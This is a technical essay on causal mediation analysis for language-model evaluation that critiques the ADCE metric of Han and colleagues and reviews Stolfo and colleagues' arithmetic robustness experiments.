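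Whether to accept it depends partly on how one reads a causal graph. Take the graph with arrows from A to M, from M to Y and from A to Y. In Pearl's reading, each variable has an equation with its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of each other:

M = f_M(A, ε_M)
Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y)

M(1) then depends only on ε_M, and Y(0, m) only on ε_Y, so cross-world independence follows. Robins's 1986 reading assumes independence only between quantities that belong to the same condition. Both readings predict the same result for every experiment on A, M and Y, but the direct effect is identified only under Pearl's. The first coin model is possible under Robins's reading but not Pearl's, because U would have to be part of both noise terms.

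Robins and Richardson constructed a case of the same type, in which someone who assumed Pearl's model would believe she had estimated the pure direct effect correctly, and no experiment on the variables in the graph could prove her wrong. The two sides debated this in Richardson, Robins and Pearl (2010), *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations*, an exchange on a causality blog. Pearl replied that counterfactuals are defined by the laws of physics, before anyone thinks of a specific intervention. His example was Newton, who concluded that the moon causes the tides without considering how to move the moon. Richardson answered that he and Robins objected to untestable assumptions that yield identification claims, not to counterfactuals themselves. In their view, a researcher who adopts a model of Pearl's kind claims knowledge that even colleagues running randomized experiments on the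 same variables wouldn't have.

Pearl shows that Y(0, M(1)) can have a definite meaning, but not that researchers can find its value. It has a definite meaning in both coin models, yet its value differs between them. However, a rule that only experimentally testable claims are scientific would exclude a lot. Robins and Richardson themselves list reasons to doubt such a rule: many experiments are unethical or infeasible, the people in an experiment may differ from the population of interest, and every experiment relies on the untestable assumption that the intervention changed only what it was supposed to change.

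The size of the error varies. Andrews and Didelez simulated the knee example with 327,680 parameter combinations they considered plausible and compared the mediation formula with the true effects. When quality of life was a yes-or-no variable, the error never exceeded 0.04, but some of the true effects were also small. In one case, the true pure direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, an error of almost 70%.

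The problem described above arises when researchers can observe each unit in only one condition. Robins and Greenland noted in 1992 that it would disappear if researchers could expose a person to one condition, return them to exactly their earlier state, and then expose them to the other. This is rarely possible with patients but usually possible with a computer program. For example, researchers could run the first coin model with A = 1, record the mediator, restart with the same random draws, set A = 0, and set the mediator to the recorded value. The outcome would be 0 every time, whereas in the second model it would be 0 only half the time. The same procedure works on a language model with replayed noise, so researchers don't need to assume cross-world independence as long as they can set the mediator separately from the cause. They can do so when the mediator is a value inside the network,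 which they can copy from one run to another.

### The missing sentence

When the mediator is the wording of the question, a researcher can run the model on any text as many times as needed, but no text combines the old meaning with the new wording, as Y(0, M(1)) requires. A text with exactly the wording "What is MASK times 20?" doesn't contain the 50, so it lacks the old meaning. Any text that supplies the 50 some other way, such as "Let MASK be 50. What is MASK times 20?", has a different wording.

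Han and colleagues call this a paradox and conclude that the indirect effect, as they define it, is unobservable. In medicine, the missing outcome could have happened, since a patient who took the drug could have gone without it. But no possible event produces the missing outcome for the masked question, which violates the positivity assumption described above. Repeating the experiment, fixing the noise or testing more questions therefore can't supply that outcome.

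Whether a researcher can run a prompt with the old meaning and the new wording depends on the edit. For example, changing "What is 50 times 20?" to "What is thirty times 20?" changes the number and also switches it from digits to a word. "What is fifty times 20?" has the old meaning in the new format, so a researcher can run it. The difficulty arises when the new wording removes or replaces the words that carried the meaning, as masking a number does.

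### Checking the assumptions for edited questions

In an appendix, Han and colleagues claim that their setting satisfies consistency, positivity and sequential ignorability. Their formal statement of positivity includes the standard condition that every value of the mediator has a nonzero probability under every value of the cause. They also require every answer to have a nonzero probability for every combination of cause and mediator. The mediation formula doesn't need this second condition, and an ideal model would violate it, because its answer would never change after an edit to the wording only.

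Their next argument supports a weaker claim. They concede that an edit to the deep structure always changes the surface structure, but argue that for any given d, each wording consistent with d has some probability of occurring. The formula, however, requires the answers to questions with the old meaning and the wording s(T=1). By their own account of the paradox, that wording isn't consistent with the old meaning, so the argument doesn't cover this combination. A later proof in the appendix relies on the premise that T = 0 necessarily leads to s(T=0). If so, whenever the two wordings differ, s(T=1) has zero probability when T = 0, and positivity as they define it fails.

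They justify consistency by arguing that the causal graph contains all relevant variables, so no unobserved factor can influence the wording or the answer. That argument addresses confounding, whereas consistency depends on whether each condition is well defined. The setting meets this requirement fairly well, because for one specific edited text, with the noise fixed, the observed answer is the potential answer more or less by construction. The label T = 1 is vaguer, since it covers masking the 50, masking the 20 and letting another language model rephrase the question. Y(1) therefore describes the answers to whatever texts the editing procedure produces, and a different procedure could give a different effect.

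The first part of sequential ignorability holds because the researchers make both kinds of edit to every question. For the second part, Han and colleagues rely on the completeness of the graph and the independence of d and s. But they state that independence conditional on the text x, and fixing the text fixes both its meaning and its wording. Two constants are always independent, so the statement would be true of any question and doesn't show how meaning and wording vary together across questions. Even a complete graph implies the cross-world part of the condition only in Pearl's reading.

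If we analyze one question at a time, the second condition holds but positivity fails completely. With a fixed editing procedure, s(T=1) is a single text for each question, and a constant is independent of everything. For the same reason, that text never occurs with T = 0. If we pool many questions, a wording that results from changing the meaning of one question may also occur as a wording-only edit of another, but the second condition becomes doubtful. For instance, questions with long numbers might have odder wordings after an edit and also be harder for the model. Adjusting for the length of the numbers and other features would help, but adjusting for everything would mean analyzing one question at a time again, and positivity would fail.

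Whether positivity holds also depends on how finely we describe the surface structure. If s is the exact string of characters, it determines d, so we can't change the meaning while holding the string constant, and positivity fails for every pair of different meanings. If s is a coarser feature, such as the template, positivity can hold. For example, every pair of numbers fits both "What is ... times ...?" and "Compute the product of ... and ...". An edit from "What is 50 times 20?" to "Compute the product of 30 and 20" changes both the numbers and the template, while "Compute the product of 50 and 20" combines the old meaning with the new template.

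If only the template is held constant, every difference it doesn't capture counts as meaning. But "50" and "30" are also different characters, and one may be more frequent than the other in the text the model learned from. A model that had stored thousands of multiplication questions with their answers could look up the matching string. It would reply "1000" to one of the two "product" sentences and "600" to the other, as would a model that multiplies. Both models would have a direct effect of 1, although the lookup model never multiplies. The direct effect would then show only that the answer depends on the part of the text that carries the meaning.

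We can make s more detailed by including the number of digits, whether the numbers are round, or how common they are. Each addition rules out another wording-based explanation, but leaves fewer pairs of sentences that match in s and differ in meaning. For masked questions, a coarse s might record only that one word is missing. "What MASK 50 times 20?" and "What is MASK times 20?" then match in s, which is roughly what Han and colleagues rely on when they substitute one wording for the other. With this s, the position of the gap and the kind of missing word count as meaning.

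### Bounds

Without assuming cross-world independence, a researcher can still calculate which values of the effect are compatible with the data. Andrews and Didelez give formulas for the case where the cause, mediator and outcome each have two values. They assume consistency, positivity and independence within each condition, but make no assumptions across conditions.

The average of Y(0, M(1)) is the sum, over the values of m, of the probability that M(1) = m and Y(0, m) = 1 both hold. The data determine the probability of each event separately. The probability that both hold is at most the smaller of these two probabilities, and at least the larger of 0 and their sum minus 1. In the example with plain and odd wordings, M(1) is plain with probability 0.2 and odd with probability 0.8. When the meaning stays the same, the rate of changed answers is 0.10 for plain wordings and 0.30 for odd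 ones.

- Lowest possible average: max(0, 0.2 + 0.10 − 1) + max(0, 0.8 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.10
- Highest possible average: min(0.2, 0.10) + min(0.8, 0.30) = 0.40

The rate of changed answers after edits to the meaning is 0.88 (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.95), so the total direct effect lies between 0.48 and 0.78. The mediation formula's 0.62 is one value in that range, and only the cross-world assumption justifies choosing it over the others. These bounds are narrow enough to be useful, but for the coin models they run from 0 to 1. The first model is at the upper end, and a third model with V = 1 − U would be at the lower end. In the knee simulation, where the true effect was −0.055, the bounds ran from −0.424 to 0.566, so they don't show whether surgery helps or harms.

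Without positivity, the data may only give a range for the total direct effect. Suppose edits to the meaning change the answer at a rate of 0.95, wording-only edits do so at a rate of 0.10, and each kind of edit always produces its own wording. We then can't observe how often the answer would change if the meaning stayed the same but the wording were that left by an edit to the meaning. This missing rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The total direct effect is 0.95 minus the missing rate, so it lies between −0.05 and 0.95. Narrowing this range takes assumptions about the model's behavior. If the wording left by an edit to the meaning is at least as disruptive as the wording left by a wording-only edit, the missing rate is at least 0.10. If changing the meaning never lowers the rate of changed answers for a given wording, the missing rate is at most 0.95. Together, these assumptions put the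 effect between 0 and 0.85.

Another option is to assume that, for each unit, the cause has the same effect at every value of the mediator, so that Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) is the same for every m. Robins showed that this no-interaction assumption identifies the direct effect without cross-world independence and even allows adjustment for measured intermediate confounders. But the assumption must hold for every unit, and Imai and colleagues report that other researchers have called this requirement "very restrictive and unrealistic". It also doesn't help with masked questions, because measuring the constant difference requires at least one wording that occurs with both meanings, and the two kinds of edit have no wording in common.

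### Interventional and separable effects

Another option is to redefine the direct effect. An interventional direct effect uses a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution of M(1) among comparable units, rather than each unit's own M(1). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure cross-world independence, and that one can drop this assumption and keep the same formulas by redefining the effects. The interventional effect is one such redefinition. In both coin models it equals 0.5, because the random draw is independent of the unit's own U. Researchers could check it with an experiment, since they can assign mediators at random.

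Interventional effects describe a population under random assignment and may not reflect what happens in any individual case. Suppose that half of the questions in a set get a new wording when their meaning changes, but the model ignores the wording of those questions. The other half keep their wording, but the model would give a different answer if it changed. Wording then transmits no effect in any question, because it either doesn't change or doesn't affect the answer. But if researchers draw wordings at random from the whole set, half of the sensitive questions get a new wording on average, so a quarter of all answers change. The interventional indirect effect is 0.25, even though the indirect effect is zero for every question. Researchers could fix this by drawing separately within each half, but only if they knew which questions belonged to which half. Andrews and Didelez add that interventional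 direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect, particularly when there is intermediate confounding. Positivity also remains necessary, because the drawn wording has to be combined with the old meaning. If the draw is "What is MASK times 20?", for example, no sentence combines that wording with the old meaning.

Separable effects are defined by splitting the treatment, without intervening on the mediator. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) describes a treatment with two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that affects it only directly. The two always occur together in existing data, but one can imagine giving them separately. If smoking raises the risk of a heart attack partly through blood pressure, a cigarette without whatever raises blood pressure would deliver only the direct component.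 Robins and Richardson proved that, in the simple graph, data on the original treatment, mediator and outcome identify the effect of such a modified treatment without any cross-world assumption. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this into a general account of direct effects that requires no counterfactuals defined in terms of the mediator.

With separable effects, the assumption is instead about the treatment's components. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) requires the components' pathways to be isolated from each other, and describes the effects as useful for developing drugs that include or exclude a particular pathway. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) argues that separable effects no longer measure mediation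 if there is an intermediate confounder.

In a question, a researcher can split the cause by splitting the edit. Changing "50" to "thirty" changes both the number and its format, and the researcher can make either change alone, giving "30" or "fifty". The researcher can then test all four versions of the question and measure every effect directly. This still assumes that the choice of number affects the answer only through its meaning, although "fifty" and "thirty" are also different words. The mask over the 50 can't be split this way, because the same action removes the number and leaves a gap in its place.

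### Estimators for text

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) addresses a related problem in using observational data to estimate how an attribute of a text affects readers. We can often reasonably assume that the text contains all the common causes of the attribute and the outcome, so adjusting for the text should remove the confounding. But the text also contains the attribute, so the attribute never varies among identical texts and there is nothing to compare. The paper proposes first learning a numerical representation of the text that keeps enough information to account for confounding but discards enough to restore overlap (another name for positivity). This representation then replaces the full text when estimating the effect.

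The method assumes that the two kinds of information can be separated, which is the same compromise as choosing a coarse s. But it learns from data what to keep, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a template by hand. If the representation drops a feature of the wording that is correlated with the meaning and independently affects the answer, the estimate attributes that feature's effect to the meaning.

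*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) divides a text into focal language, whose effect is being studied, and non-focal language, which is everything else. The isolated effect is the average effect of changing the focal language over all possible variations of the non-focal language. Estimating it requires a good approximation of the non-focal language, and leaving out something important leads to omitted variable bias. This happens, for example, when hard sums tend to be phrased formally and the approximation ignores formality. An experimenter with access to a language model can avoid some of this bias by writing the variations instead of collecting them, but the variations must still make sense with each version of the focal language.

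The isolated effect is also a different quantity from the total direct effect, because it averages over wordings instead of keeping the wording that the edit produced. Its value therefore depends on how common each wording is. With the same invented rates, it is 0.575 when plain and odd wordings are equally common, and close to 0.50 when nearly all questions have a plain wording.

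## The approximated direct effect of deep structure

The total direct effect of meaning depends on how often the answer would change if a question kept its old meaning but took the wording left by an edit to the meaning. Masked questions can't be used to measure this rate, so Han and colleagues substitute an observable one, the rate of changed answers after edits to wording only. They subtract it from the rate after edits to both meaning and wording, and call the difference the approximated direct causal effect (ADCE). The wording-only rate is also a separate measure, the approximated indirect causal effect (AICE).

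### Two substitutions

In the equation for the direct causal effect, the only term that researchers can't observe is Y(T=0, s(T=1)). Han and colleagues replace it with Y(T=0, s(T=0)), the answer after an ordinary wording-only edit:

ADCE = E[Y(T=1, s(T=1)) − Y_origin] − E[Y(T=0, s(T=0)) − Y_origin]

In the multiplication example, no question can ask for 50 times 20 in the wording "What is MASK times 20?", so the approximation uses the answer to "What MASK 50 times 20?" instead.

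The other substitution replaces each difference between answers with an indicator, written 1(...), which is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't:

ADCE = E[1(Y(T=1, s(T=1)) ≠ Y_origin)] − E[1(Y(T=0, s(T=0)) ≠ Y_origin)]

Each average is now the share of questions whose answers change. If p1 is that share after edits to the meaning and p0 is that share after wording-only edits, then ADCE = p1 − p0 and AICE = p0. A model that relies on meaning alone has p1 = 1 and p0 = 0, so its ADCE is 1. A model that never changes its answer has an ADCE of 0, as does a model that changes its answer after any edit. The lowest possible ADCE is −1.

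The indicator doesn't measure whether the new answer is correct. If an edit turns the question into "How much is 10 multiplied by 50?", a model that replies 500 and a model that replies 7 both get full credit for changing their answer. This problem doesn't arise in tasks with only two possible answers, because the changed answer is then the correct one. In those tasks, ADCE equals the accuracy on questions with edited meaning plus the accuracy on reworded questions, minus 1.

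### From a set of questions to a score

Han and colleagues first run the model on the whole dataset and keep the questions it answers correctly. For each of these, they make pairs of edited versions, one with a new meaning and one with only new wording. They then run the model on all the edited questions, calculate how often its answer changes for each kind of edit, and subtract one rate from the other. Their multiplication set has 1,000 questions, and they make two pairs of edits for each question they keep. If a model answers 710 correctly, they run it on 2,840 edited questions, half of each kind.

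Keeping only the questions a model first answers correctly makes p0 easy to interpret as the error rate on reworded questions. But each model is then tested on a different set, and a strong model's set includes hard questions that a weak model got wrong. The set also includes questions the model got right by luck. Suppose a model samples its answers at random and has a 60% chance of getting some question right. If it succeeds the first time, it will still fail 40% of the time when asked the identical question again, and p0 will include those failures. This noise raises p0 but can't raise p1 much when p1 is already close to 1, so ADCE falls.

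The way of editing depends on the task. Where particular words carry the meaning, Han and colleagues mask one of them, and for the other half of the pair they mask the nearest word that doesn't carry meaning. Where no such words stand out, they have another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rephrase the question. One pair of each kind, with the correct answers in brackets:

| | Masking | Rephrasing |
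|---|---|---|
| Original | What is 50 times 20? (1000) | Where is a doormat likely to be in front of? (front door) |
| Meaning and wording edited | What is MASK times 20? (none) | Where is a doormat least likely to be placed in front of? (facade) |
| Only wording edited | What MASK 50 times 20? (1000) | Where is a doormat most likely to be placed in front of? (front door) |

Masking needs a list of the words that carry meaning. For multiplication, the list is the numbers and the word "times". For GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, it contains digits, number words and a few others such as "plus", "dozen" and "twice". It leaves out "half", although Han and colleagues name it as a core word in the robe problem. It also leaves out "more" and "fewer", which often appear next to a number. Masking "more" in "Tom has 5 more apples than Ann" makes it unclear who has more apples, but the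 procedure would treat this as a wording-only edit. Such mistakes raise p0 and lower ADCE.

For rephrasing, Claude gets the question, the answer options and the correct answer, and is told to rewrite the question so that a different option becomes correct. Claude then checks the edit by answering the rewritten question. The edit passes if this answer differs from the original answer. Otherwise, Claude tries again, up to ten times. To make the other half of the pair, Claude changes as few words as possible in the rewritten question to make the original answer correct again. This edit passes if Claude's answer matches the original.

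The self-check tests only whether Claude picks a suitable option, so odd questions can get through. One published example asks "Using newspapers to wrap gifts is one way to practice your what?" and gives "money" as the correct answer. The check is also circular for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is one of the twelve models that Han and colleagues evaluate. An edit to the meaning passes only if Claude's answer changes, and a wording-only edit passes only if it stays the same. p1 and p0 count these same events, so if Claude answers consistently, its ADCE on the rephrased tasks will be close to 1 by construction.

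### The error in the approximation

In their appendix, Han and colleagues identify ADCE with the total direct effect. Their own formulas give a different result. Let Ŷ be 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and shorten s(T=1) and s(T=0) to s1 and s0. The appendix measures the total effect from T = 0, which gives

TE = E[Ŷ(1, s1)] − E[Ŷ(0, s0)] = p1 − p0 = ADCE

Subtracting the total direct effect shows how far off the approximation is:

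ADCE − TDE
= {E[Ŷ(1, s1)] − E[Ŷ(0, s0)]} − {E[Ŷ(1, s1)] − E[Ŷ(0, s1)]}
= E[Ŷ(0, s1)] − E[Ŷ(0, s0)]
= PIE

ADCE is therefore the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect. With the four invented rates used earlier, ADCE is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, whereas the total direct effect is 0.65. The extra 0.20 is the pure indirect effect, which is the effect of changing one damaged wording to the other while the meaning stays the same. Separating the two causal paths requires a third rate, but the two groups of edited questions provide only two.

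The error doubles when ADCE is compared with AICE, because the approximation subtracts from the effect of wording the same amount that it adds to the effect of meaning. In the invented example, the true direct effect is 0.65 and the indirect effect, as the main text defines it, is 0.30, so the true gap is 0.35. ADCE is 0.85 and AICE is 0.10, so the approximated gap is 0.75. This overstates the gap by 0.40, while ADCE alone overstates the direct effect by 0.20.

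The pure indirect effect can also be negative, which makes ADCE too low. This would happen if, apart from the lost meaning, masking "is" disrupted a model's answers more than masking the 50. If the wording left by an edit that changes the meaning is at least as disruptive as the wording left by one that keeps it, the error is zero or positive, and ADCE is an upper limit on the total direct effect.

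### Why the edits are small

The error is zero if both wordings would change the answer equally often when the meaning is kept. This happens if the model ignores wording, or if the two wordings are alike in every respect that affects the model. The researchers have some control over the second condition. In their slides on the method, Han and colleagues ask for the two wordings to be "as similar as possible". That is why they mask a neighboring word rather than any word, and why Claude works from the question with the edited meaning when it restores the original answer.

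The doormat pair comes close to this ideal. Its two edited questions are identical except that one has "least" where the other has "most". If we take the surface structure to be the rest of the sentence, it is the same in both questions and the error disappears. Any difficulty a model has with the word "least" then counts as part of the meaning.

Masked pairs are less convincing. Most readers can guess the missing word in "What MASK 50 times 20?", but a gap where a number belongs looks like missing information. A model might answer that the question is incomplete, even if it could find the number elsewhere. Two gaps one word apart may therefore have very different effects. Nobody can write the question that would settle this, so the size of the error remains unknown. Masking several filler words in turn would be a partial check. If p0 barely changes from one to the next, the position of the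 gap probably has little effect on that model, although this would not directly test a gap in place of a number.

Keeping the two edits similar can also make the wording-only version less like the original question. One original item reads "The tabletop is square. So, the tabletop is rectangular", which is valid. The edit to the meaning replaces "rectangular" with "large", which makes the inference invalid. The wording-only version, which is supposed to keep the meaning, reads "The tabletop is square and large. So, the tabletop is large." It closely resembles the invalid version and keeps the original label, but answering it no longer requires knowing that squares are rectangles. If the new item is easier, p0 is too low and ADCE is too high.

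### Necessity and sufficiency

Han and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects ADCE to two older measures of causation. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define these measures, and a third that combines them, for a cause and an outcome that each either occur or don't:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. It is relevant in court, for example when someone falls ill after exposure to a chemical.
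- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

Every case that counts toward PNS either had the cause, and then also the outcome, or had neither. This gives an identity:

PNS = P(both occurred) · PN + P(neither occurred) · PS

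Here the cause is the edit to the meaning (T = 1) and the outcome is a changed answer. Tian and Pearl show that two assumptions make all three measures computable. One is that nothing confounds the cause and the outcome, which is reasonable because the researchers choose the edits. The other is monotonicity, meaning that the cause never prevents the outcome. For the edited questions, this rules out any question whose answer would change after the wording-only edit but not after the edit to the meaning. Under these assumptions:

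PNS = p1 − p0
PN = (p1 − p0) / p1
PS = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

PNS is the same number as ADCE. Half of the edited questions belong to each group, so the chance that both the cause and the outcome occurred is p1/2, and the chance that neither did is (1 − p0)/2. Inserting these into the identity gives

ADCE = (p1/2) · PN + ((1 − p0)/2) · PS

This is the theorem of Han and colleagues with PN and PS swapped. Their proof treats keeping the meaning as the cause and an unchanged answer as the outcome, and replacing each event with its opposite turns necessity into sufficiency. The formula is correct for the events in the proof, but they describe it as a statement about changes to the deep structure, and for such changes PN and PS should be swapped.

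The weights cancel the denominators of PN and PS, so each of the two terms always equals (p1 − p0)/2, half of ADCE. The theorem gives a new interpretation of ADCE but adds no information beyond p1 and p0.

Han and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8b, an open model from Meta, allow a numerical check. On two-digit multiplication, the model's ADCE is 0.733 and its AICE is 0.264, so p1 is 0.997.

PN = 0.733 / 0.997 = 0.7352
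PS = 0.733 / 0.736 = 0.9959
ADCE = 0.4985 · 0.7352 + 0.3680 · 0.9959 = 0.3665 + 0.3665 = 0.733

If monotonicity holds, nearly every answer that stays the same after a wording-only edit would change after an edit to the meaning. About a quarter of the answers that change after an edit to the meaning would also change after a wording-only edit.

These experiments could avoid assuming monotonicity. The model gets both edits of every question, so with the sampling noise fixed, researchers could count the questions whose answer changes after the edit to the meaning but not after the wording-only edit. This count would give PNS directly and, unlike the theorem, would add information. It wouldn't add much for the multiplication figures, because PNS must lie between 0.733 and 0.736 even without monotonicity. The assumption fails on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, because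 ADCE is a probability under monotonicity and can't be negative, yet Han and colleagues report an ADCE of −0.071 for the same model before any further training.

Han and colleagues conclude from the theorem that ADCE measures the probability that changes to deep structure are the "sole pathway" to a changed answer. But the cause in the theorem is the whole edit, which changes the wording too. Kawakami and Tian (2024), in *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation*, divide PNS into an indirect part, which covers the cases in which changing the mediator alone would have produced the outcome, and a direct part, which covers the rest.

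Of the 100 invented questions described earlier, 85 count toward PNS. Changing the wording alone changes the answer to 20 of them, and the answers to the other 65 change only if the meaning changes. The direct part is therefore 0.65 and the indirect part 0.20, the same as the total direct effect and the pure indirect effect. ADCE corresponds to the full 0.85. Kawakami and Tian assume sequential ignorability and positivity to obtain the direct part from data, but masked questions violate positivity.

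### A lookup table with a perfect score

Han and colleagues interpret a higher ADCE as better comprehension of deep structure. A very simple program shows the problem with this interpretation. It replies "1000" if the question contains the string "50 times 20" and "I don't know" otherwise. Filler words have no effect on its answers.

The program answers only this one of the 1,000 multiplication questions correctly, so the first stage of the procedure discards the rest. Given "What MASK 50 times 20?", it finds the string and replies "1000". Given "What is MASK times 20?", it replies "I don't know", which counts as a changed answer. So p1 = 1 and p0 = 0, which gives a program that can't multiply the highest possible ADCE, 1.

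The error in the approximation doesn't cause this. If the surface structure records only that one word is missing, the total direct effect is also 1, as it was for the model that looked up stored multiplication questions. On these edits, the program satisfies Han and colleagues' definition of comprehension.

Reporting accuracy next to ADCE would expose this program, which answers one question in a thousand, but not a larger table with all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, which would score 1 on both measures. Stronger rewording would expose both tables. Neither contains "20 multiplied by 50", so the question "How much is 20 multiplied by 50?" would change their answers, raising p0 to 1 and lowering ADCE to 0. But the edits are kept small so that the two wordings stay similar, and a small edit such as masking a neighboring word leaves the stored string intact.

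Another remedy is to check the new answer. If an edit changes the 50 to 30, a model that multiplies should output "600", whereas the one-line table won't. Detecting the larger table would require numbers outside its range. ADCE can't make this distinction because it scores every answer other than the original the same.

ADCE can also be too low. A cautious model might respond to "What MASK 50 times 20?" by asking whether a word is missing. Its answer has changed, so p0 goes up and ADCE goes down, even if the model would have multiplied correctly when told to ignore the gap.

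### The case for ADCE over accuracy

Han and colleagues argue that accuracy shows whether a model gives the right answer when the meaning calls for it, but not whether the model would stop giving that answer if the meaning were different. Their slides describe this as a contrast between a causal measure and a correlational one. If a test set contains surface features that happen to correlate with the right answers, a model can reach high accuracy by using them.

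Their example is toxic comment detection. If most training comments that mention a social group are toxic, a model may learn to label every such comment as toxic. Its accuracy will be high on test comments with the same pattern. An edit that makes a toxic comment harmless but keeps the mention of the group reveals the shortcut, because the model still labels the comment toxic. This lowers p1 and therefore ADCE. In experiments with deliberately skewed training data, Han and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high on test comments with the same pattern while ADCE fell.

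This is an advantage over accuracy on an unedited test set, but it depends on the edit. If the edit to the meaning also removes the mention of the group, the model's label changes for the wrong reason and ADCE stays high. It would be fairer to compare ADCE with accuracy on the edited questions. In a task with two labels, as shown above, ADCE is the sum of two such accuracies minus 1, so the benefit comes from editing the questions in contrasting pairs, not from scoring them differently.

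Han and colleagues also claim that ADCE is less sensitive than accuracy to wrong labels in the dataset. The claim is plausible because ADCE compares the model's answers with each other, and the first stage removes most questions with wrong labels. But their evidence is unusable because the table of results for wrong labels contains exactly the same numbers as the table for misspelled questions. In both, ADCE falls from 0.733 to 0.444. One of the tables is presumably a copying error.

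For masked questions, ADCE may be close to accuracy. "What is MASK times 20?" has no answer, so almost any model that isn't reciting will give a reply other than "1000", and p1 will be close to 1. ADCE is then approximately 1 − p0, which is the accuracy on reworded questions. For Llama-3-8b on multiplication, ADCE is 0.733 and that accuracy is 0.736. When two models both have a p1 close to 1, the difference between their ADCE scores comes almost entirely from how accurately they answer questions with damaged wording.

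## Experiments that edit the question

Before ADCE existed, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) edited the meaning and the wording of arithmetic word problems separately in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*. They counted the changed answers, a practice that Han and colleagues later adopted.

### Numbers, operations and stories

Suppose Mark has 12 trees, plants 13 more, and the model must give the total. Stolfo and colleagues split such a problem into the numbers (12 and 13), the operation (addition) and the story (Mark and his trees). The numbers and the operation are the deep structure, and the story is the surface structure. Slightly simplified, their causal graph has these paths to the answer:

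numbers and operation → correct result → answer
numbers → answer
story → answer

Someone who solves the problem properly uses only the top path. A model's answer might also depend on the trees or on the number 12 itself, for instance because 12 is common in its training text. Stolfo and colleagues call effects that bypass the correct result "direct". In their graph, a direct effect is therefore a fault, while for Han and colleagues the direct effect is the desirable influence of meaning.

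The experiments measure the total effect of the numbers by replacing them with random ones, which normally changes the correct result. To measure the direct effect, they use new numbers that give the same result. A school with 13 buildings of 10 classrooms each becomes one with 65 buildings of 2 classrooms each, so the total is still 130. Anyone can write this question, so the direct effect doesn't depend on a missing sentence, unlike the direct effect for masked questions. Similarly, replacing the story with one that needs a different operation measures the total effect of the text, and replacing it with one that has the same operation and numbers measures the direct effect of the wording. For example, 6 cases of 17 T-shirts become 17 friends who need 6 tickets each.

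No available edit changes only the operation, so Stolfo and colleagues compare the total effect of the text with the direct effect of the story. This difference has the same form as ADCE. Its error is probably smaller, because the replacement stories in both groups are ordinary problems from the same datasets, whereas in ADCE a sentence with a masked number may look odder than one with a masked filler word. The two groups of stories still differ somewhat, because a division story uses words like "shares" that an addition story doesn't need.

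The experiments used 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three, filled with whole numbers up to 300. Each prompt ended just before the result, so the model had to produce it without working through any steps. The thirteen main models were versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and GPT-3, ranging from a compressed GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 Davinci. Stolfo and colleagues measured each effect both as the share of cases in which the most probable number changed and as the relative change in the probability of the correct result.

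The two measures gave very different results for the mid-sized models. Measured by relative probability, the total effect of the numbers was 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX. Measured by changed answers, the two effects were almost equal, so these models changed their answer about as often when the result stayed the same as when it changed. A ratio of two probabilities can be huge when one of them is close to zero. If the probability of a result rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, it grows 200-fold, but another number may still be more probable.

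The largest GPT-3 models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, had the highest direct effect of all on relative probability, which is a poor result, but they did much better than the other models on changed answers. Stolfo and colleagues report an 84% difference between the total and direct effects of the numbers for Davinci-003, and a 76% difference for the text. The direct effect of the numbers on this model's answers rose from 0.17 to 0.87 when questions had three numbers instead of two, meaning that 87% of its answers changed after edits that did not change the correct result.

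Ordinary arithmetic errors could produce what looks like extreme sensitivity to irrelevant details, because Stolfo and colleagues didn't restrict the test to problems the model could solve. If a model is right with probability a on each problem, independently, and its wrong answers never coincide, its answer changes at a rate of 1 − a². A direct effect of 0.17 then corresponds to an accuracy of 91%, and 0.87 to an accuracy of 36%. The model may just have been bad at problems with three numbers. This explanation also fits the results in the appendix, where the direct effects of the numbers and the story tended to be lower on templates with higher accuracy (correlations of −0.26 and −0.36).

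The effects of model size and training were hard to separate. In the LLaMA family, the gap between total and direct effects grew with the number of parameters. But GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, had a smaller gap (5.2%) than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA (9.0%). Training that LLaMA model on general instructions to produce Alpaca raised the gap only to 9.5%. In one control, Stolfo and colleagues deleted the question from each problem and kept the story. The total and direct effects became about equal, as they should if the models had been responding to the question and not to patterns in the templates.

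### Twelve models on five tasks

Han and colleagues edited only questions that the model had first answered correctly, which avoids most of the confusion with arithmetic errors. They tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024: five Llama models from Meta, three from Mistral, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The tasks were multiplication, school math problems (GSM8k), unscrambling words ("hte" for "the"), judging whether one sentence follows from another (analytic entailment), and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA).

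For most models and tasks, ADCE was positive. Han and colleagues also plotted it against accuracy and fitted a straight line for each task:

| Task | Questions | Edit | Slope | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit multiplication | 1,000 | Masking | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| GSM8k | 1,319 | Masking | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Word unscrambling | 1,000 | Masking | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Analytic entailment | 70 | Rephrasing | 1.64 | −0.61 | 0.86 |
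| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | Rephrasing | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

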